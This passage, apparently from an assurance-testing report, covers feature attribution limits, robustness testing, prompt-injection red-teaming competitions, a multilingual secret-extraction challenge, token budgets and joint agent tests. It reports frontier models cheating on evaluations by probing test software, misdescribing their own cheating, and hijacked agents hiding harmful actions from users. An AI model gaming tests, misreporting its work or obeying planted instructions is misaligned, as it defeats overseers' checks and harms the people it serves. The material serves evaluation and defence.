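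The two methods are closely related because a common version of SHAP also fits a linear formula. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) notes that this version's weights make the formula's coefficients equal the Shapley values.

### What critics have proved

The debt example is mild compared with some that researchers have constructed. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with two yes-or-no features. The prediction is always 1 if the first feature is 1; otherwise it is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. When both features are 1, the first alone determines the prediction, yet SHAP gives it a score of 0 and gives the second 0.25.

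*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already shown that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, so the fault doesn't come from approximation. Létoffé and colleagues add that this can also happen in smooth models with continuous inputs. These examples prove that SHAP can mislead, but they don't show how often it does in practice.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that, like SHAP, are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, as in the loan example. It is linear if, in a model where features don't interact, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. According to the theorem, for a reasonably flexible model such as a neural network, someone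 who sees only these attributions can't be sure of doing better than guessing at questions such as whether a higher income would raise the score.

Two models can respond in opposite ways to small changes in an applicant's data and still produce the same SHAP attributions, because SHAP also depends on how each model treats very different applicants. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, training ten neural networks on each. SHAP performed close to guessing, both at telling whether to increase or decrease a feature and at identifying features that had little effect. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

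In their example from medicine, researchers working on a clinical trial treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. As with debt in the loan example, a value of zero doesn't justify that conclusion.

Retraining creates another problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties when features are strongly correlated:

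- It reflects the model accurately.
- It stays the same when the developer retrains the model.
- It puts every feature in order, without ties.

A computer has checked the proof. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Across 20 versions trained on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income as the most important feature in about half and the debt ratio in the rest. American lenders have to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, so the reasons in an applicant's letter could change with the random seed. The conclusion of an audit that uses SHAP to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for race could change in the same way.

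Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the attributions, which reduces reversals to below 1% but leaves equally important features tied. This is practical for a small credit model, but a lender that wants to explain a particular decision needs the attributions of the model that made it, which the average doesn't provide.

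### The defence of SHAP

Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a feature to be "unknown". Suppose SHAP has to fill in an applicant's missing debt value. It can sample debts from people with similar incomes, which keeps the invented applicants realistic. But a feature the model never uses can then receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. SHAP can also sample debts from anyone in the data. This gives unused features no credit, but it may test the model on combinations of values that never occur.

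*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right version depends on the purpose. A bank that wants to know how its model works should choose the second, while a scientist looking for patterns in the data may prefer the first. On this view, many of SHAP's odd results come from using the wrong version. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that the first version can give counterintuitive results when data is sparse.

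This defence is fair, but it relies on users knowing that there was a choice to make, and a company that runs a government toolkit and receives a bar chart may not know that. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) therefore advises against such explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear meaning.

Some of SHAP's strongest critics want to repair it. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) keep the Shapley formula but change its value function, v(S), to 1 if the features in S are enough to guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The deciding feature in the two-feature model above would then receive all the credit.

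Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and the new version on 11 datasets, using a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small flower dataset. They call this "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the flower dataset. The comparison shows that the two methods disagree, but it doesn't show that the new one leads to better decisions.

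Other defenders, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, cite SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and its contribution to discoveries in science and business. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour. Both sides have a point, because a scientist can use SHAP to find a promising idea and then test it with an experiment, while a refused loan applicant usually has only the explanation to go on.

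SHAP is safest on simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The fictional loan company in AI Verify's sample report used a logistic regression, which is linear until its last step turns the total into a probability. SHAP's bars can describe that model well if the software calculates them before the last step, although correlated features could still swap ranks after retraining.

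For a more complex model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a feature directly by changing it and running the model again. A lender can find out whether a higher income would help an applicant by trying 20 incomes and comparing the scores. This method answers one question at a time, but it shows how the model actually behaves.

### Five problems with text

Unlike a loan application, a prompt has no fixed list of features. The tester could score tokens, words, sentences or documents, and the results may differ. Suppose a claimant writes, "I have not repaid my last advance. Can I get another?" A word-level method might attribute the model's answer mostly to "not" or "repaid", while a sentence-level method would attribute it to the first sentence. The second result is less detailed but easier for a benefits officer to use.

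Removing a word is also harder than removing a number from a table. If the tester deletes "not" from the claimant's message, the sentence is still grammatical but means the opposite, so the change in the answer measures the difference between two claimants' situations. Replacing "not" with a blank or a special symbol gives the model text unlike anything in its training data, and any change in the answer may only reflect that.

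*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this problem into account in its definition of a faithful attribution. The first condition is that the scores predict, within a stated margin, what happens when a tester changes the input. The second is that the changed input is of a kind found in the model's training data, which is rarely true of text with blanks in it. Some methods avoid deletion by calculating how the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word. These methods fail the first condition because a tester can swap or delete a word but can't change it by a tiny amount.

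The tester also has to decide which output to explain. A credit model returns one score, but a language model generates its answer one token at a time, each with its own probability. A tester could explain one token, the probability of the whole answer, or the presence of a particular claim. For the claimant's question, the most useful target is probably whether the answer says she can have another advance. An explanation of the exact wording might mostly cover incidental choices, such as why the chatbot wrote "unfortunately".

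The same prompt can also produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares ways of dealing with this. If the tester saves the first answer for each set of features and reuses it, the attributions add up properly, but they depend on which answers happened to come first. Averaging several answers gives more stable results, but requires more model runs and doesn't guarantee that the attributions add up.

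The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. The exact formula needs a value for every possible set of features. With two features there are four sets, but with 20 there are 1,048,576. Treating each token as a feature, a 1,000-token prompt has 2^1,000 sets, a number with 302 digits. No computer could run the model that many times, so every practical method for long prompts takes a shortcut.

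Shortcuts for computing Shapley values change what the values mean. Training a second network to predict the attributions adds that network's errors. *TokenShapley* (2025) relies on nearest-neighbour models, which judge a new case by the most similar stored ones, because exact Shapley values are quick to compute for them. The values are exact for the nearest-neighbour calculation, but a tester still has to check that they describe the language model. *llmSHAP* also tests scoring a few neighbouring features at a time, which is faster but loses the mathematical guarantees that made Shapley values attractive.

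### How faithful are the new methods?

Researchers usually check an attribution by editing the prompt. If the attribution is good, the answer should stay the same when they keep only the highest-scoring parts and change when they remove only those parts.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applied such checks to models that wrote biographies from source text, treating the models as black boxes. The second check was limited for every method because the models could still write something plausible from their training after the important sentences were removed. A weak result could therefore mean either that the attribution was wrong or that the model didn't need the source. LIME and simple word matching also did well on one measure partly because the sentences they chose shared words with the answer.

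*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that two existing checks on attribution methods could favour one method over another because its scores were higher on average, not because they were more accurate. It proposes keeping the same amount of information from the prompt for each method being compared. Even then, some methods picked out a few words that were enough to produce the answer, while others spread the credit across much of the prompt. The best method therefore depends on whether a tester wants the shortest sufficient explanation or a complete list of influences.

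Some tests are also small. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods on six models but only seven prompts. A test of this size can show that a method works as intended, but a hospital or council would need to test it on far more prompts, and on its own documents, to know whether to rely on it.

Attribution is harder still when a model writes out its reasoning, because the final answer depends on the model's earlier words as well as the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces each generated token back to all the tokens before it, then averages the results to get scores for whole sentences. This is a sensible way to follow an influence through several steps, but averaging can hide a decisive word. If "not" settles the answer but the other 20 words in its sentence have little effect, the sentence may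 get a low score.

### Scoring passages instead of words

For an application that searches documents before answering, the best redesign is to treat each retrieved passage as one feature. The personnel chatbot that gave an employee the wrong notice period for parental leave had retrieved four passages, which can be combined into only 16 sets, counting the empty set. A tester could run each set five times, for a total of 80 calls to the model, and record how often the answer contains the wrong notice period. The passage from the old version of the procedure should receive nearly all the attribution.

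A passage is also easier to remove than a word. The chatbot already receives different numbers of passages for different questions, so a prompt with one passage removed still looks normal.

If the office only wants to find the faulty document, it could remove one passage at a time. Five runs with all four passages and five with each one missing would take only 25 calls. This method fails if two passages contain the same error. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so the answer stays wrong and both passages appear harmless. The Shapley value would give each of them half the credit, because it also includes sets with neither passage. This is a good reason to run the full calculation when the documents overlap.

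The tester should also report how the chatbot answers with no passages. If it answers correctly from memory, every passage will get a low score, even one that fully supports the answer.

The grounding score in Singapore's Starter Kit tests whether a passage supports an answer, which is different from attribution. Grounding is usually more important for the public, because a claimant needs a correct answer and a source to check it against. Attribution is more useful to engineers who have to find out why an answer was wrong. An office with little money should start with grounding and use attribution on the answers that fail.

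### Attribution for agents

For an agent, feature attribution also has to account for tools and a series of steps. *AgentSHAP* (2025) treats each tool as a feature. It runs the agent with different sets of tools and measures how similar each final response is to the one the agent gives with all the tools. For eight tools there are 256 sets, and *AgentSHAP* tests about 130. Testing the same proportion for 20 tools would still take more than 500,000 runs.

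The results could help a developer decide which tools an agent needs. They are less useful for finding mistakes, because the method compares what the agent writes at the end. For example, it would miss the benefits agent's duplicate payment, because the agent reported only one payment.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared attribution with an analysis of whole transcripts. They first tested SHAP and LIME on classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. When they made small changes to the text, the feature rankings stayed fairly stable for a logistic regression (correlation 0.86) but were less stable for a small neural network (0.61).

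They then examined agents on two benchmarks. In one, an agent handled 50 airline customer-service tasks. A model judge, GPT-5, read each transcript without knowing the result and checked it for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the situation. Losing track was the clearest sign of failure. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this fault, compared with 73.5% of the others.

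For the attribution test, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a run succeeded from the six kinds of fault, then applied SHAP to the model. SHAP ranked failure to follow the user's intent first and losing track second. The ranking summarizes the runs as a whole reasonably well, but doesn't identify the step at which any one run failed.

The comparison is uneven. SHAP received only six yes-or-no values for each run and no information about individual steps, so it could not have found the step. It also explained the logistic regression, not the agent. The transcript results have weaknesses too. The percentages for losing track fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper elsewhere reports 28 and 22. With only 50 runs, the true gap in success rates could be from about 8 to 64 percentage points. On the second benchmark, which used web tasks, the agent succeeded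 in only 2 of 33 attempts, too few to compare successes with failures.

The conclusion is still probably right, for a more basic reason. If a tester removes a search result from the third step, the agent may choose a different tool in the fourth and act differently from then on, so the change in the final outcome doesn't show how much the search result mattered in the original run. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that attribution could still help explain a single step if the tester also records which tools were available and what the agent had already found out. Attribution would then supplement the transcript, which testers need anyway to check what the agent did.

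### Simpler explanations and visible reasoning

AI Verify's checklist limits its test of feature contributions to traditional AI. For models that are hard to explain, including generative ones, AI Verify Foundation suggests "counterfactual prompts" and word clouds. Counterfactual prompts are the better suggestion. They are a form of perturbation test, similar to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for predictive models. For example, an office could ask about an advance 20 times with a sentence about the claimant's children and 20 times without it, then compare the answers. A word cloud shows which words are common in a set of texts, but common words may have no influence on the answer.

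The checklist also allows for cases where a particular output cannot be explained. A company may then need other measures, such as clear responsibility for decisions. This is realistic, but it replaces a technical test with a process check.

Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this text may leave out what drove the answer. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

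### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies the numbers inside a model as it works. Its most ambitious branch tries to break a model into understandable parts and describe how they produce its behaviour. If that succeeded, an auditor could find out why a model gave an answer instead of guessing from its inputs and outputs.

The largest teams have scaled back this ambition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy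 monitors that inspect their internal activity.

Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal numbers into readable text, a newer technique it calls natural language autoencoders. A translation can be fluent but wrong, so a tester needs other evidence to check it against.

Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including the UK AISI cyber test in which agents took action against real organisations. Investigators want to know what led the model to act, but a transcript may show only what it did. An auditor would want a similar explanation, though here the developer is investigating its own model.

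Outside researchers can do similar work on open-weight models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, could detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A regulator that only wants to detect harmful text is therefore usually better off using a trained classifier if it has labelled examples.

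Neurons were more useful for finding things that ordinary tests miss. They helped auditors discover hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyber attacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The model would have scored lower on a benchmark and so seemed safe.

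Some of these tools are free, including the J++ lens, which lists concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released code for it in *Circuits Updates*. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, and the method has no agreed error rate or pass mark that an assurance standard could use.

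All these tools require access to the model's internals, so a council that rents a closed model has to rely on the developer's findings or on an outside tester with access.

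## Do robustness tests carry over?

Robustness tests carry over, with a redesign, for checking whether ordinary variation, such as a typing error, makes a language-model application less accurate. They don't show whether the application can withstand deliberate attacks, because an attacker searches for one change that works, even if thousands of others fail. Public bodies now test resistance to attacks by recruiting people to carry them out.

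### Adding noise

The older test, as in AI Verify's sample loan report, compares a model's accuracy before and after the tester adds noise to the inputs. Suppose a lender's model classifies 880 of 1,000 past applicants correctly. The tester changes each applicant's income at random by up to 2%, and the model now classifies 850 correctly, a drop of three percentage points. The recorded outcomes are still valid, because someone who defaulted would almost certainly still have defaulted with an income 1% higher.

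Dioptra, a free testing platform from NIST, extends this idea to deliberate attacks. *Motivation*, a page in its documentation, describes three kinds of attack on predictive models. An attacker can alter the input, corrupt the training data, or query the model to learn about its data or parameters. The main example is image classification, where an attacker might add noise that people can hardly see or stick a printed patch on a real object. Researchers can swap in different datasets, models, attacks and defences, and Dioptra records each experiment so that others can repeat it.

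NIST still maintains Dioptra. The software was in an early "alpha" state from 2022 until July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. The Python software index PyPI (2026) dates version 1.0.0 to 17 January 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 19 February. NIST (2026) held a webinar in June on new features and on using Dioptra to train models with genomic data.

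The ready-made components listed in NIST's *Dioptra* run models built with PyTorch or TensorFlow, two common machine-learning libraries. A user could write a plugin to connect Dioptra to a language model, but would also have to supply suitable tests. The US Department of Energy has a related platform, the Mjölnir AI Testbed. Energy companies upload their models to it for adversarial tests, so they can't use it to test closed models that they rent.

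### Rewording the prompt

Testers can't change a sentence by 2%, as they can a number, so the AI Verify Foundation's robustness test for generative AI alters benchmark prompts with synonyms, typing errors or different punctuation. Bias tests that swap the names on CVs use a similar technique.

A small change to a prompt can reverse its meaning, as deleting words can in feature attribution. One wrong letter turns "I am now working" into "I am not working", so somebody has to read the reworded prompts before the test.

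Suppose a benefits office asks its chatbot 200 questions, then asks them again with a synonym or typing error in each. The score falls from 180 correct answers (90%) to 168 (84%). Twenty answers change from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right.

Some of those 28 changes may be due to chance, so the office also asks the original questions again. This time seven answers go from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Chance alone therefore changes about 13 answers, nearly half as many as rewording did.

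The margin of error for the six-point drop depends on the number of questions, n, and the number of times the office runs each wording, k:

margin = 1.96 × √[ (B + W/k) / n ]

W is the variation between runs of the same prompt. B measures how much the real effect of rewording differs from one question to another. In this example, if both wordings are equally variable, W is about 0.065 (13 ÷ 200) and B is about 0.071. Adding runs reduces only the part of the error that comes from W.

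If the office wants to know the drop only for its own 200 questions, not for what NIST calls generalised accuracy, the formula no longer includes B.

| Questions | Runs of each wording | Total answers | Margin for similar questions | Margin for these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 5.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 200 | 20 | 8,000 | 3.8 points | 0.8 points |
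| 400 | 1 | 800 | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |

The public will ask questions that aren't in the test, so the office should care most about the fourth column. Five runs are a reasonable default, but after that the office should write more questions.

Showing that one question is fragile takes many more runs. If the chatbot answers the original wording correctly 90% of the time and the new wording 70% of the time, the office needs about 60 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That effort makes sense only for questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

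### Accidents and attacks

A noise test estimates an average, but security depends on the worst case:

- Robustness to accidents: the average score over random changes to the input.
- Robustness to attack: the lowest score over all the changes an attacker could make.

Suppose one rewording in 1,000 makes the chatbot reveal another claimant's address. The chatbot still scores 99.9% on average, but an attacker who finds that rewording can reuse it and share it.

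AI Verify's checklist obscures this difference by listing "adversarial perturbation" and typing errors in the same test. If a tester combined 95 harmless typing errors with five attacks that all succeeded, the chatbot would score 95%, so the two kinds of input need separate scores.

The checklist also has three process checks on attacks, covering defences added during training, monitoring of requests, and action against suspicious users, such as suspending their accounts. These checks suit a chatbot attacked by its own user. They are less useful against agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. If a letter to the benefits office contained such instructions, the user would be the employee who gave the agent the letter, and suspending that employee's account would not stop the attacker.

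Fixed sets of attacks are better tests than random noise, but they quickly become outdated. For example, *Responsible AI Bench*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), includes 50 adversarial prompts on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. Such a set is useful for comparing models on known problems, but a real attacker can see which prompts fail and try something else.

### A competition to hijack agents

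CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions as one answer to this problem, because participants adapt as real attackers do. The testing company Gray Swan hosted the competition CAISI describes, with support from UK AISI and several AI developers. It lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Gray Swan and its partners designed 41 scenarios in which an agent used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In each, the agent had an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email, and the participant controlled part of what the agent would read. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. A program checked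 the action, and a separate judge scored the reply.

The final analysis covers 464 participants and 271,588 attempts against 13 frontier models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, including at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even the lowest attack success rate leaves a risk that repeated attempts will succeed. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Successes also accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

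The figures are also lower because an attack counts as successful only if it stays hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. For a benefits office, a payment to a criminal's account is a failure even if the agent reports it.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between scores on a hard science benchmark and attack success was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant, though 13 models are too few to rule out a real link. A buyer therefore can't use a general capability score in place of a security test.

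After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test set built from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

The competition's testing software is public, but it comes with only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model in the study. If a council tried them on a chatbot built on one of those closed models, the chatbot would probably resist them all and the council would learn almost nothing. Keeping the stronger attacks private is sensible, since criminals could use them too. Gray Swan offers to run the full set on request, and CAISI and UK AISI have all the data.

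Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attack, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually know less. But the rates are averages over people of widely varying skill, so an expert with the same information could succeed more often. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which may have affected the results.

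Newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Repeating the competition is probably the best way to keep such a test current, but it depends on continued funding and on developers' willingness to take part.

Red teaming can also lead directly to repairs. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) reports that CAISI found security vulnerabilities at three leading American AI companies, all of which fixed them. One of the vulnerabilities could have let an attacker compromise ChatGPT's agent mode.

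### Singapore's test across languages

Singapore's 2026 challenge tested whether applications leak confidential data, and whether they do so more easily in some languages. More than 80 people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries spent three hours attacking seven simulated applications (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026). Each application contained a secret piece of text, which participants tried to extract in English and in a regional language such as Khmer, Thai or Malay.

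IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request through language or dialect | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spellings or encodings | 22% | 53% |
| Appeals to authority, politeness or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

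IMDA concludes that most types of attack worked better in regional languages. The difference was large for unusual spellings and moderate for hidden purposes, but negligible for technical tasks. Appeals to authority and custom worked better in English. Participants attacked the same seven applications in both languages, so what they learned in one could have helped them in the other.

In the most striking example, a participant extracted the secret immediately with a simple question in Khmer but needed more than an hour and 58 techniques in English, according to IMDA's first account, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). That account says that English required a more complex argument, whereas the later report describes 58 attempts with the same generic prompt. Either way, this is one person's experience with one application, so it shows that a large gap is possible but not how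 common such gaps are.

Participants also saw the same prompt succeed once and fail another time. In IMDA's detailed example, the secret text had changed between the two runs, so the difference may not have been due to chance alone. A cleaner test would repeat the prompt with the secret unchanged. IMDA is still right that a single refusal doesn't show that an application is secure, and that testers should repeat each attack with small variations.

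The success rates don't apply to commercial products in general, because IMDA used simulated applications, some with deliberately weak defences, built on two fairly small models. The rates also can't be compared with those from the hijacking competition, because the tasks and the rules for success differed. The language results are more widely useful, since they give a public service good reason to repeat its security tests in every language it supports. IMDA recommends involving native speakers and including prompts that mix languages.

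### Reporting the results

Testers can still compare a system's output before and after a change to its input, but they have to reword the input without changing its meaning instead of adding numerical noise. They also have to repeat the runs to separate the effect of rewording from chance. Testing against attacks requires a different method, in which skilled people or programs can adapt to what the system does.

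A report on such a test should state how many attempts the attackers made, what they knew, how long they had and in which scenarios they succeeded. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%. That estimate applies only to attackers with similar skill and information, and a better-informed attacker could succeed on the first try.

Because every model in the competition failed, Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do as well as training it to resist attacks. A benefits office could require an employee to approve any payment to a new bank account. This safeguard is also much easier to test than the model. The tester enters such a payment without approval and checks that the payment software blocks it, however the request is worded.

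## Which tests fail when the system is an agent?

A test of single answers doesn't show how often an agent will complete whole tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would score 98% on such a test, but it would complete a task of ten independent steps only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) and a task of 50 such steps about 36% of the time.

Real agents may do better than this calculation predicts, because they notice some of their mistakes. An agent that repaired half of them would have an effective success rate of 99% per step and would finish the ten-step task about 90% of the time. Agents may also do worse, because by the later steps they work from a long and messy record. A tester can measure the actual success rate only by running the whole task.

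A public service also needs the agent to succeed repeatedly. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task each time, it will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). But an agent that always handles nine kinds of letter and always fails on a tenth could also average 90%. The benefits office's agent, which passed 83 of 100 runs, is closer to this second pattern. It passed every run on 16 of the 20 letters, whereas an agent with an independent 83% chance of passing each run would be expected to do so on only about eight.

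Many published agent scores use pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k attempts. This measure suits hacking tests, because a criminal needs only one success, but it does not suit a government office that must get every payment right. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 99.6% on pass@8 but would get all eight runs right only 0.4% of the time.

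Most of the assumptions behind older tests also fail when a system acts over many steps. The tester can no longer fix the inputs in advance, because each of the agent's queries determines what it reads next. Several routes to a payment may be correct, so no single stored answer covers them all. The output includes every change the agent makes to the database. Two runs that differ in the second step may have little in common by the tenth. Tests for differences between groups are less affected, since a tester can still compare the final payments to men and women.

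### The token limit changes the score

Testers limit how many tokens an agent can use, mainly to control costs. An agent that reaches the limit fails, even if it was about to finish.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models far more tokens than usual. They used five benchmarks and ran each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the model was told whether each answer it submitted was correct. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run.

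| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
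| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are imprecise, with reported margins of 10 to 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently.

The effect is clearest in cyber security. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrower cyber tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. The institute also estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. For the best current models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Two careful testers who set different limits could therefore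 report horizons for the same model that differ by a factor of seven.

A fixed token limit affects long tasks first. In cyber security and software engineering, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. The limit also affects estimates of progress. Among models from the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster when AISI measured them with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

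The size of the hidden ability depends on the token budget at which the comparison starts. AISI says that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering results by about 25%, while the table shows gains of around one point or less. These findings are compatible because the table starts from the top of the range of token budgets that evaluators already use.

These results are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do than to how an office agent will perform. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of the submitted answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right, but only 9.3 when it was not told. Attackers can usually see whether an attack worked, but a benefits agent seldom finds out whether a payment was right, and it can't send several payments and have only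 the best one count. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

An office should therefore test its agent with the token limit it will have in use, and score what the agent actually did. An institute that wants to know whether a model could be dangerous should raise the limit until the results level off, and publish the results at every limit tested. Testing at high limits is expensive, and AISI is still working on ways to predict the results from cheaper runs.

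### Passing a test by cheating

An agent can also score higher than it deserves by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software to see whether it leaks the answer. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

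The institute used a language model to check transcripts from its cyber capability evaluations, and found that every model it examined had tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. The gap between these two is probably real, but the rates for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are too close to rank. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often.

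These figures count attempts, including failed ones, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. They are also minimum estimates, because the monitor can miss cases. For its published capability results, AISI also has people review transcripts, and it says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results. However, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

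Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

The same problem could arise in the benefits office's test, in which the scorer looks for one £45 payment in the database. An agent with permission to edit the database could add a payment record without sending any money and still pass. The scorer should check the payment system's log, which the agent can't edit.

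The office also has to decide how to count cheating. Suppose the agent passes 83 of 100 runs, but 8 of those passes turn out to be cheats. Counting the cheats as failures gives a score of 75%, while leaving those runs out gives 75 of 92, or 82%. The lower figure is more useful because it shows how often the agent did the job properly. If the office doesn't report which method it used, one agent could look better than another only because its cheats were counted differently.

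### The 2025 joint test

In July 2025 the international network of AI institutes announced the results of its first joint test of agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they did not name the models.

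Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They also translated 132 simulated tools, such as software for reading files or sending money, into each language. Two models each attempted every task once in each language.

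| Kind of task | Example | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Find a fake passport | The agent refuses |
| Harmless request, with a planted instruction in something the agent reads | Read a file that tells the agent to send private data to a stranger | The planted instruction has no effect |
| Harmless request that is vague or carries a hidden risk | Post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password | The agent avoids the risk or asks the user |

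The larger model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. Both did worse than models in the network's previous exercise, which used conversations, although the tasks and models were different.

These pass rates measure both safety and competence. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request or, in the third kind of task, couldn't operate a tool. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A pass rate of 23% therefore doesn't mean that the model did something harmful in the other 77%.

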